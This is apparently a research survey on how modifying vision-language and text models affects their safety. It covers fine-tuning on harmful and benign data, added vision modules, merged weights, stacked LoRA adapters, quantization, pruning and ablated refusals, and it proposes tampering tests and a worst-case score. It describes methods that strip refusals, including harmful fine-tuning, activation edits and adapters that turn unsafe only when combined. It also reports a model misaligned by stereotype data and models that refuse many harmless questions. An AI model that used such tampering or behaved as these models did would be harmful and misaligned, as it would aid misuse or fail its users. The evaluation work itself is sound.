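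Gulati and Raval's training data, which they call Faces, consists of about 1,800 photographs of people, each with a question and answer written by language models and based on a racial stereotype. They fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 of these examples, using LoRA adapters of different ranks. The rank is the inner width of the two added matrices, so an adapter of rank 128 has sixteen times as many trainable numbers as one of rank 8.

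The test prompts were unrelated to race or faces. They included 150 text questions on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and 250 questions about everyday photographs. The model answered each prompt three times, and another vision-language model, GLM-4.6V, scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100. Gulati and Raval took the worst score for each prompt and averaged them across all prompts.

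Before fine-tuning, Gemma scored 1.4 on image prompts. After fine-tuning with a rank-8 adapter, it scored 39.1 on image prompts and only 1.2 on text. With a rank-128 adapter, it scored 70.7 on image prompts and 41.2 on text. Raising the rank to 256 added less than a point on image prompts.

Under the judge's instructions, scores in the seventies are for clearly harmful answers that a well-aligned model would never give, and scores in the thirties are for early warning signs, such as softer refusals and missing warnings. An average score can still combine very harmful answers with harmless ones.

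If the results for rank 8 are right, a text-only check could miss the damage completely. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model on its own images, and some answers in the data contain prejudiced remarks about patients. A colleague who tested the model with only text questions could get a score near zero and approve it, even though it gives offensive answers about photographs.

Gulati and Raval's misalignment score measures how badly a model answers ordinary requests, while most safety suites, including MM-SafetyBench, measure how it responds to harmful ones. A derivative could do well on one test and poorly on the other, so a low attack success rate wouldn't rule out the problem they found.

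### How far to trust the gap

Gulati and Raval's main comparison uses one small model and their own test prompts, and it is not yet known whether larger models behave the same way. They acknowledge that they focused on a single model and relied mainly on an automated judge.

Keeping the worst of three answers gives higher scores than averaging them. At rank 128, the image score is 70.7 with the worst answer and 55.2 with the average. But Gulati and Raval report that image scores remain higher than text scores at every rank when the answers are averaged, so the choice affects the size of the scores more than the comparison between images and text.

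A bigger problem is that the text and image prompts ask about different things. A question about arithmetic gives a model fewer opportunities to say something offensive than a photograph of a street does. All the training examples also included a picture, so the image prompts resembled them more closely. A model fine-tuned on harmful text might show a smaller gap or the opposite one. A tester would have to ask the same question in both forms to isolate the effect of the picture.

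The judge may also have scored answers about images more harshly. Its instructions list misrepresenting the picture as a possible sign of misalignment, an error that can't occur on a text question. In one example, the fine-tuned model described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the image, and the judge scored the answer 95. Some of the image score may therefore be due to the model becoming worse at describing pictures. The judge also had instructions to choose the higher range whenever it was unsure.

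Finally, the same result, 39.12 ± 1.51, appears for two experiments. One used the rank 8 adapter trained only on harmful examples. The other tested how much harmful data it takes, with 10% harmful examples and the rest benign. A copying mistake is more likely than two experiments agreeing to the second decimal place in both the score and its margin of error. If there was a mistake, either the size of the gap at rank 8 or the effect of 10% harmful data is unknown, depending on which result is wrong. The gap at rank 128 doesn't depend on either result.

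Even with these doubts, the rise from 1.4 to 70.7 is too large to dismiss. The scores for text and image prompts also differ enough that a tester should run both.

### Ordinary data can move refusals either way

For most users, the effect of benign fine-tuning matters more than the effect of fine-tuning on racial stereotypes. The cleaned version of LLaVA-1.5 and the HoliSafe results, in which more ordinary data came with a higher ASR, both come close to testing benign fine-tuning. But neither involves fine-tuning a finished vision-language model only on harmless image data, as the hospital would.

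*The Forgotten Shield* (2026) deals with restoring safety in medical vision-language models, and *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs* (2025) deals with models that learn one image task after another. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), fine-tuning the backbone alone raised the share of harmful requests that a vision-language model didn't refuse from 0.38% to 45.38%.

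There is much more evidence for text-only models, and *TamperBench* (2026) includes benign fine-tuning as a standard test for them. The most useful comparison is in a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, which includes original experiments on several small language models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that two of those models refused.

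| Text-only model and training | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary data | 82% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary data with 5% harmful examples | 82% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, overfitted to a few harmless answers | 74% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary data | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary data with 5% harmful examples | 100% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B, overfitted to a few harmless answers | 100% | 22% |

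Li and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on 5,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests then rose by 13 percentage points. The test had only 100 requests, but a rise that large is still probably more than chance. Part of it could come from wording, if the fine-tuned model phrased its refusals in a way that the scoring picked up more easily. Qwen already refused every request before fine-tuning, so its rate could only stay the same or fall.

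Overfitting means training a model on so few examples, for so long, that it memorises them. In this case every example was harmless, so a filter for harmful content would have found nothing, yet both models stopped refusing most of the requests they had refused before. Few users would overfit a model this badly on purpose, but an inexperienced user with a small dataset could come closer to it than they realise.

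Before fine-tuning, Llama refused 82% of requests in one experiment and 74% in the other. The weights were the same, but the rates differ because the second experiment used a different test, with 50 requests.

Other text-only studies have found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety far more. *Skin-Deep* (2026) trained LoRA adapters for seven language models on small numbers of harmless examples. Five of the seven originally complied with at most 4% of harmful requests, but after 25 examples all seven complied with at least 96%. This is hard to reconcile with the small changes that Li and colleagues found after 5,000 examples, unless the choice of examples or the training settings matter far more than the amount of data.

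Fine-tuning on harmful examples has a more predictable effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard LoRA training on just ten such examples left another text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, with an attack success rate between 72% and 79%.

### Why the effect depends on the data

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, propose an explanation for why fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a language model's safety. They argue that the effect depends on whether the training teaches the model to answer questions it would previously have refused. Harmful fine-tuning does this, while ordinary data mostly contains questions the model would have answered anyway. They found that ordinary data had only a modest effect.

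Models refuse some harmless requests, often because the requests sound dangerous. Training a model to answer many of these can make it more willing to answer requests in general, including harmful ones. According to Wang and colleagues, this willingness spreads to other requests only if the change in behaviour is large and the model can't fit the examples by learning a narrow rule.

They tested the second condition with two harmless datasets that an 8-billion-parameter language model initially refused at almost the same rate, 91% and 94%. The model's attack success rate was 69% after training on the first dataset and 5% after training on the second, which, unlike the first, allowed a narrow rule. They ran each condition only once, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

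The explanation fits Zong and colleagues' results, where visual instruction tuning made models answer more of both the harmless and the unsafe questions. It also suggests that the hospital could weaken a model's safety unintentionally. If the model kept declining to discuss photographs of wounds, staff might fine-tune it on thousands of such photographs with proper medical answers, which would train it to answer where it used to refuse. Wang and colleagues tested only text, so the hospital would have to measure whether the model also refused fewer harmful requests.

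The similarity between a model's safety-training data and its fine-tuning data may also affect how well its refusals last. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that a language model's refusals weakened more when the two datasets were similar. The difference in harmfulness was as much as 10.33%, and it appeared with both harmful and benign data. Users of an open-weight model seldom have its safety-training data, so they can't easily check the similarity in advance.

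The layout of the fine-tuning examples could also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work on language models in which harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats reduced safety the most.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how safe the model was beforehand. Gulati and Raval took the misaligned model they had studied most, which scored 70.7, and fine-tuned it again on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject. Its score fell to 40.8. Harmless data can therefore repair some of the damage in a misaligned model, but a model that already refuses everything it should has no such damage to repair.

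They also tried to remove the damage without retraining. They calculated the average difference c between the activations of the fine-tuned model and those of the original, and then subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran:

h′ = h − α·c

Here h stands for the activations at one layer and α sets the strength. The best setting lowered the score from 70.7 to 50.4. This suggests that part of the change lies along a single direction in the activations, but much of it doesn't. At another layer, the same strength left the score at 69.1. Gulati and Raval think this is because the model's answers had become less coherent.

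### Why the method matters too

Results are mixed on whether changing fewer weights does less harm. Gulati and Raval's results suggest that it does, since higher ranks gave worse scores. Zong and colleagues found the opposite when they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. On AdvBench, the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B had an attack success rate of 10.6%, compared with 6.5% for the fully fine-tuned version.

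They suspected that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data and so picked up more from the 247 unsafe examples. When they retrained without those examples, the two versions had almost the same ASR (6.0% and 5.8%), which supports this explanation. LoRA also usually uses a higher learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, so the comparison may not show the effect of LoRA alone.

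The learning rate is a particular worry because users have a reason to raise it. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned text-only models for specific tasks and found that the higher of two learning rates generally gave better accuracy. It also found that such fine-tuning weakened safety, and it disputes an earlier conclusion that users are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

A user who tests a derivative model only on its intended task may not notice that it has become less safe. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) compared the loss of safety with the loss of capability in models that take speech as input. After benign fine-tuning, the attack success rate against Kimi-Audio on AdvBench rose by 53.5 percentage points, while the model's accuracy on a reasoning test fell by 5.3 points.

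## Exchanged vision modules, merged weights and ablated refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights a model already has. Other modifications attach new parts, add weights that somebody else trained, average two models or round the weights to fewer bits. Most measurements of how these changes affect refusals come from text-only models. The best multimodal evidence concerns attaching an encoder and a vision connector to a finished language model, a step in the development of many vision-language models.

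### Adding vision to a language model

*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, by researchers at KAIST and NAVER Cloud, examines this step from start to finish. The backbone was Llama 2 Chat 7B, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The team attached OpenAI's CLIP image encoder to it through a new two-layer connector and followed LLaVA-1.5's training recipe.

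In the first stage, they trained only the connector. In the second, they trained the connector and backbone together on questions about pictures and kept the encoder frozen. They had already removed every example with text that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe or a picture that another classifier flagged, so that harmful data would not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with Vicuna-7B as the backbone.

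| Model | ASR, text prompts | ASR, image prompts | Refusal rate, harmless questions (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 10.4% | Cannot process images | 68.0% |
| The same model with vision | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.6% | Cannot process images | 27.3% |
| The same model with vision | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% |

On text prompts, the ASR rose about fivefold for both backbones. A capability test would not have revealed this, because Llama's average score on seven language benchmarks stayed at 51.4%.

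The size of the increase depends heavily on the prompts. WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, appears to account for nearly nine tenths of the weight in the text average. Llama's ASR rose from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak and from 6.5% to 26.2% on the plainer requests in SorryBench. Zong and colleagues had found a rise of only about three points from Vicuna-7B to LLaVA-1.5-7B on AdvBench.

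The harmless questions give mixed evidence on why the ASR rose. Llama refused far fewer of them after the training, which suggests it had become more willing to answer in general. But Vicuna's refusals of harmless questions barely changed while its ASR went from 11.6% to 58.7%, so general willingness can't be the whole explanation. Llama's starting rate of 68.0% is also uncertain, because Zong and colleagues' results imply about 32% for the same backbone, and the KAIST paper describes two ways of counting refusals, by keywords and with GPT-4.

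The image scores also call for caution. LLaVA-1.5-7B averages 97.3% in this study, far above its earlier averages on MM-SafetyBench. The judge, Llama Guard 3, may be stricter here because it reads the harmful prompt along with the answer. The 96.2% is also only the finished model's score and doesn't measure a change.

The KAIST team conclude that the adaptation itself weakens safety, even with safe data. Their filtering makes this conclusion more likely, though Llama Guard may have missed some harmful examples. They also didn't train the backbone on the same conversations without the pictures, which would show whether the pictures mattered or whether any further training of this length would have had a similar effect.

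### Separating the backbone from the picture

A text-only prompt never passes through the encoder or the connector, and the backbone didn't change during the first training stage. After that stage, the model must therefore have answered text prompts exactly as the original language model did, so the whole rise on text prompts comes from the second stage.

The same reasoning applies when developers add vision to a model without changing its backbone, as Lee and colleagues did when they gave GLM-5.2 an encoder and trained only the connector. Such a model would score the same as the original on a text-only safety suite, apart from random variation in its answers. That score would still be valid for text, but it would not show how safely the model handles images.

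To measure both effects, a tester needs the same harmful requests in text form and in image form. The total change then splits into two parts:

image ASR of the new model − text ASR of the backbone
= (text ASR of the new model − text ASR of the backbone)
+ (image ASR of the new model − text ASR of the new model)

The first bracket is the effect of training on the backbone, which is 44 points for Llama. The second bracket is the effect of moving the request into a picture, which is unknown because the study's text and image suites contain different requests.

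*MSTS* (2025) contains 400 suitable prompts, whose full meaning emerges only from the text and image together. In its tests, models responded more safely when given the requests in text alone. *Text2VLM* (2025) offers another source of prompts by converting existing text-only safety sets into image form. LLaVA and VILA models refused the converted prompts less often than the text originals, especially when the requests were medical.

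The effect of replacing a finished vision-language model's encoder is harder to isolate, because a connector trained for one encoder usually won't fit another. The tester would have to keep the backbone fixed and train a connector for each encoder on the same data. There is some reason to expect an effect, since *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* cites several studies that made models more robust to deliberately distorted images by retraining only the encoder. But resisting distorted images isn't the same as declining harmful requests, and no published study seems to have exchanged one encoder for another and rescored the model on a safety suite.

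### Layers 6 to 14

Earlier research on language models identified layers 6 to 14 as especially important for recognising and refusing harmful requests. The KAIST team checked whether adding vision changed these layers. They gave harmful questions to the original Llama and to the version with vision, recorded the activations at the last token in each layer, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two models' activations.

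The similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and lower still in the deepest ones. This pattern alone doesn't show where the damage occurred. Each layer works on the output of the previous layer, so a change early in the network also alters everything after it.

The team therefore ran a better test, in which they froze some of the backbone's layers during the second stage:

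| Frozen layers | ASR, text prompts | ASR, image prompts | Accuracy on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 was the only measure that helped. It kept the text ASR 17 points lower without reducing accuracy, but the rate was still about four times the original Llama's, and the image ASR hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the refusals Llama had learned were mostly tied to text.

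The first row should match the earlier result for Llama with vision, but that result gave a text ASR of 54.4%. The safety figures in this row are almost identical to those for Vicuna with vision, so the row may contain the Vicuna figures by mistake. If 54.4% is right, the benefit is 13 points instead of 17. In the separate Vicuna experiment, freezing the same layers lowered the text ASR from 58.7% to 47.6%, so the benefit is probably real.

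### What restoring the refusals cost

The team then tried to restore safety with VLGuard in two ways, by mixing it into the second training stage and by training the finished model on it.

| Llama with vision | ASR, text prompts | ASR, image prompts | Refusal rate, harmless questions | Accuracy on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
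| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |

With VLGuard mixed in, the average ASR on pictures was only 3.1%, but the model still gave unsafe answers to 39.5% of the prompts in SIUO, where the picture and the text are harmless separately. SIUO has so few prompts that this barely affects the average, which is dominated by MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. The text ASR also stayed high.

Training on VLGuard afterwards brought both ASRs below 1%, but the model then refused nearly three quarters of XSTest's harmless questions. The lower accuracy on image tasks comes almost entirely from one benchmark, MME, where the score dropped from 61.2% to 2.0%. On the other two benchmarks, the model lost only three to five points. MME's questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2% suggests that the model refused or answered in a form the scoring didn't accept,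 rather than lost the ability to interpret pictures.

The researchers also trained on preferences between pairs of answers, with a different backbone, Tulu 2. Text-only preference data lowered the image ASR only slightly, from 95.4% to 90.8%. Preference data with images lowered it to 14.0%, but refusals of harmless questions rose from 14.4% to 42.0%.

### Merging as a remedy

Since training for both goals had such drawbacks, the KAIST team turned to merging. They took the overcautious model that they had trained on VLGuard afterwards, and a second model that they had trained further on ordinary conversations about pictures. Both came from the same Llama with vision. The merged weights were

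θ_merged = 0.4·θ_cautious + 0.6·θ_conversational

The merged model had an ASR of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images, and an accuracy of 61.6% on image tasks. It was about as safe as the cautious model and nearly as capable as the one without safety training. Two more elaborate merging methods gave similar results.

The team chose the 4:6 ratio by comparing safety and accuracy at different ratios, apparently on the same benchmarks they used for the final results, which tends to make the chosen ratio look better than it is. Merging also worked less well for Vicuna. It lowered the refusal rate on harmless questions from 92.8% to 31.1%, but accuracy on image tasks reached only 49.4%, compared with 61.1% before any safety training.

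The Vicuna results show that a merged model's score cannot be calculated from its parents' scores. The cautious parent had an image ASR of 1.1% and the conversational parent had one of 93.1%. Their average is about 47%, but the merged model's ASR was also 1.1%.

In these experiments the safer parent's behavior prevailed. Research on text-only models has found the opposite. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues in which a single unsafe model could dominate a merge, and in which merging could produce an unsafe model even when every parent was safe. One possible reason for the difference is that the KAIST team's cautious parent refused so often that its refusals persisted after merging. The refusals of a parent with more moderate safety training might not persist as well, and the team warns that merging may work less well when the parents' training differs.

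*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examines another common kind of merge, which averages an instruction-tuned model with its base model. For Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scores on a test of toxic language became less safe as the base model's share grew, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. The paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. The measurements are compatible with this claim, but averaging doesn't guarantee it, since a merged model can behave differently from both parents.

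Gemma 3 12B can process images, but both of those tests used only text. Of the merging results here, only KAIST's come from image test suites, and the researchers designed those merges to improve safety. There seem to be no comparable results for merges meant to combine skills, such as chart reading and a new language. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) finds a related gap in work on text-only models, where researchers have mostly tested safety-preserving merges with fixed prompts on narrow sets of models or skills.

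A useful test would score every parent and the merged model on the same suite with the same judge, and report the merging method and ratio. Without the parents' scores, a tester can't tell whether merging weakened the refusals or one parent had already lost them.

### Exchanged and stacked LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter has no safety score of its own, because it can't answer anything without a base model. If the hospital tests its model with the X-ray adapter, which changes the weights by Δ_X, it measures S(θ + Δ_X). The adapter for referral letters changes the weights by Δ_R, and its score with the same base model, S(θ + Δ_R), depends on different training data and can be higher or lower. Even adapters trained on the same data can have very different effects, as Gulati and Raval found when they varied the rank.

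Attaching both adapters produces a third model, θ + Δ_X + Δ_R. The weight changes add up, but their effects on the model's answers may not. As a much simplified example, suppose a model refuses a request whenever some internal signal is 10 or higher. A harmful request produces a signal of 16, and each adapter lowers it by 4. With either adapter alone the signal is 12 and the model refuses, but with both it is 8 and the model complies, so testing each adapter separately would not reveal the problem.

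This can happen with real text-only models. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports that a model can stay safe with each adapter alone and become unsafe only when particular adapters are combined. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten adapters can form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, even if the strength of each adapter is fixed.

Stacking can damage ordinary abilities as well. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, combined four public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. The model's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on school mathematics and from 62.8% to 44.5% on a coding test. With each adapter at half strength, the mathematics score was almost unchanged from the original, at 70.5%. They didn't measure refusals, but the result shows that any description of a tested model should include the strength of its adapters.

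Aharon and colleagues also checked whether public adapters fit the model they would modify. To pass, an adapter had to match its base model exactly and change the weights enough to matter. Only 7.5% of a random sample of 80 did both. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3. Another changed the weights so little that the model behaved the same without it. A safety tester who got the same ASR with and without this second adapter might wrongly conclude that adapters of its kind are safe.

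Nobody appears to have published comparable image-suite scores for a vision-language model with exchanged or stacked adapters. Such a test would need to use the same checkpoint, encoder, connector, prompts and judge throughout, and score the base model, each adapter alone and the combinations that people use.

### Quantization and pruning

Quantization affects every weight it covers, usually slightly. In text-only models, its effect on safety varies. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) summarises earlier studies of models quantized after training. One found that moderate quantization may make a model more resistant to attacks, while excessive quantization can make it less resistant. Safety results were more consistently bad for models trained with quantization in mind.

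The measured effect of quantization on a model's safety can depend on the test suite. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B before and after quantization with the AWQ method. The share of safe answers fell from 93.8% to 93.2% on one suite and from 93.1% to 89.5% on another.

Quantization can also restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. *Q-realign* (2026) does this by adjusting the quantization step. A label such as "4-bit" is therefore little guide to a model's safety unless the quantization method is also given.

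Researchers studying quantized vision-language models have mostly measured properties other than safety. *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B for accuracy and for how well their confidence matched their accuracy. At four bits, performance stayed within about two points of the original. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) covers CLIP-type models but not chat models such as LLaVA, and it does not address malicious use.

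One study, *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026), did measure refusals. It tested LLaVA-v1.6-13B on 420 harmful prompts with pictures, each with a harmless counterpart. In 226 of the harmful prompts the harm was in the text, in 150 it was in the picture, and in 44 it was in writing inside the picture. The study compared 4-bit quantization with pruning and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort the answers.

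| Version | Genuine refusal | Incoherent answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

After quantization, the model refused about 21 fewer of the 420 prompts, a difference that could partly be chance. Heavy pruning had a clearer effect. The model refused far less often, and more than a fifth of its answers made no sense. The share of harmful answers still fell from 61.0% to 56.1%, so reporting only the ASR would make the pruned model look safer.

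Elluru and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that influence refusals. They ran the model on matched harmless and harmful inputs, copied one component's activations from the harmless run into the harmful one, and measured how this shifted the balance between words such as "Sorry" and "Sure". The vision connector had the largest effect of any component. Yet when they pruned only half of the connector, genuine refusals fell only to 35.8%. Pruning the 30 components that seemed most important for safety did no more damage than pruning 30 random ones. Refusals in this model seem to depend on many parts, so a tester can't conclude that a compressed model is safe by checking that one part is intact.

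This is one older model that already complied with most harmful requests, and a model with stronger refusals could lose more of them or fewer. To measure the effect in another model, a tester would need to keep the generation settings the same, count incoherent answers separately, and record the quantization method, the number of bits and which parts were compressed.

### Ablated refusals

*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists direct edits that suppress refusals as one known way to weaken a language model's safety. None of the six newer image suites compared earlier includes a score for a model whose refusals have been ablated.

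## How to test a model after modifying it

Most studies that modify vision-language models and measure their safety cover one or two models, with different modifications, prompts and judges across studies. Several teams have built more systematic tampering tests for text-only language models. A version for vision-language models could borrow much from these tests, but it would also need some checks that text models don't require.

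### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it by modifying it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harms from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

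The team fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in several ways. One version almost never refused harmful requests. Others also had extra training in biology or cybersecurity. The team assumed an attacker who had technical skill, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

On one set of long biology questions, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge of biology. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

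To judge whether the release would add to existing risks, the team compared the fine-tuned versions with four other models. One was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The other three were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which anyone could already download.

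On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. The extra cybersecurity training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 in that area. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase open models' biological capabilities but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

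The team didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models and so underestimated how dangerous they could become. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Random error matters more, since some scores have confidence intervals several points wide. The team also worked with a near-final checkpoint instead of the exact weights OpenAI released. OpenAI kept the modified versions private, so outsiders can't rerun the tests on them.

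### Nine modifications of 21 models

OpenAI's study covers one model and used the resources of a very large company. *TamperBench* applies nine modifications to each of 21 open-weight language models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Two are benign fine-tuning on passages from books, one updating all the weights and the other training a LoRA adapter. Six are forms of harmful fine-tuning. The ninth changes the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

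After each modification, the team measured safety with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful text prompts with a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1. The score depends on whether the model complied and on how specific and convincing its answer was, so an average of 0.85 does not mean an attack success rate of 85%. The team measured capability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects.

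The results are worst cases by design. For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the team tried 40 combinations of training settings. They discarded any version that lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score, then reported the most harmful remaining version. Without this limit, the search sometimes picked a badly damaged model. One version of Qwen3-8B that looked very harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, so its answers would probably have been of little use to an attacker.

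Even with the limit, every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

A high worst-case score doesn't necessarily mean that tampering caused most of the harm. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before anyone modified it. Readers need both scores to tell whether a model lost its refusals through tampering or rarely refused in the first place.

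Benign fine-tuning did much less damage than the malicious modifications. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two benign methods and 0.85 after the malicious ones. The 0.35 comes from the most harmful of the acceptable settings, so an ordinary user who fine-tuned the model once would probably see a smaller effect.

The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Only one, TAR, clearly lowered the worst-case score, from 0.88 to 0.76. But TAR scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Without the capability score, TAR would have looked like a much better defence than it was.

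### What tampering predicts about other attacks

Tampering tests may also be useful to developers who never publish their weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare them to designing buildings to withstand several times the expected load. A search for dangerous prompts shows only the worst behaviour the testers found, but tampering might reveal a weakness before anybody finds a prompt that exploits it.

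Researchers tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B with eight different methods, producing 65 versions of the model. They then tried to restore the knowledge in 11 ways, five of which used prompts and six of which changed the model's weights or activations.

The results for one of the most successful removal methods show why the difference between prompt attacks and tampering matters. The original Llama answered 70% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. After the removal it got 26% right, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised this only to 28%, which suggests that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering method raised it to 66%.

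The more effective of two fine-tuning methods did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute contributed another prompt attack, which it kept secret from the researchers who built the defences. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 versions. So a fine-tuning result usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks could achieve, including attacks the defenders had never seen.

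The evidence is narrow because all 65 versions descend from the same Llama model, and 64 of them are snapshots from only eight kinds of training. Adding tampering results also improved prediction only modestly, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 when Che and colleagues used some attacks to predict the worst result from prompts.

Pruning and benign fine-tuning were still useful tests, because versions that recovered more knowledge after them also tended to recover more under the Institute's secret attack. If this held for other models, a test with ordinary data could also provide some information about deliberate misuse.

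The team repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama that other people had trained, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but the results of the two methods did not correlate reliably, which the researchers attribute to the small number of models. The lack of a reliable correlation limits what can be concluded from their study about image suites, most of which measure refusals and not hidden knowledge.

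### From text to pictures

None of these three studies uses image prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss can't process images, so Wallace and colleagues used 101 text-only questions from a virology test that normally includes laboratory images. All of TamperBench's safety prompts are text, and Che and colleagues tested only versions of a text model.

Researchers have run tampering tests with pictures on a smaller scale. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) scored two vision-language models on SIUO before and after changing their activations. The share of safe answers fell by up to 65 percentage points, while over 98% of outputs stayed coherent. Gulati and Raval tested a fine-tuned Gemma, and Elluru and colleagues tested a compressed LLaVA. These studies used different modifications, prompts and measures, so readers can't use the results to rank models by how well their safety survives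 changes.

An image version of TamperBench would need harmful requests in both text and picture form, because a text-only check can miss damage that appears when the model is given a photograph. It would also need modifications that don't apply to text models, such as retraining the vision connector while the backbone stays fixed. Finally, it would need its own capability test, because MMLU-Pro contains no pictures and a derivative could keep its full score after losing the ability to read a label or recognise a camera.

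### Defining the worst case

A developer could summarise the results in a single worst-case score. Let M be a stated set of modifications and c a limit on their cost. Let C be the model's score on an ordinary picture task. With S as the ASR on one safety suite, the worst case is

W(θ) = the highest S(T(θ)) over all T in M
for which cost(T) ≤ c and C(T(θ)) ≥ 0.9 × C(θ)

The figure 0.9 follows TamperBench's limit of a 10% loss of capability, though a developer could choose a different figure. M should include "no change" so that W(θ) is never lower than the released checkpoint's score.

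Take a hypothetical document-reading model with three derivatives, all within the cost limit:

| Hypothetical change | ASR | Accuracy at reading pictures | Counts towards W(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% | Yes |
| LoRA adapter trained on forms | 15% | 82% | Yes |
| 4-bit quantization | 11% | 78% | Yes |
| Merge with a captioning model | 24% | 55% | No |

The merged model has the highest ASR, but its accuracy is below the limit of 72%, so W(θ) is 15%. The developer should still publish the merged model's row, since somebody might use that model to write captions. If all three derivatives had failed the capability test, W(θ) would have been 10%, the original model's score. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that the model's safety survives modification, so the developer would also have to report how many derivatives counted toward W(θ).

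M is harder to choose, because people can modify a model in countless ways. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. Fine-tuning alone can vary in its data, learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm, and there is no general understanding of which variations a tester could safely skip. TamperBench makes 40 attempts at each of eight kinds of fine-tuning on 21 models, a total of 6,720 training runs, which don't cover merging or quantization.

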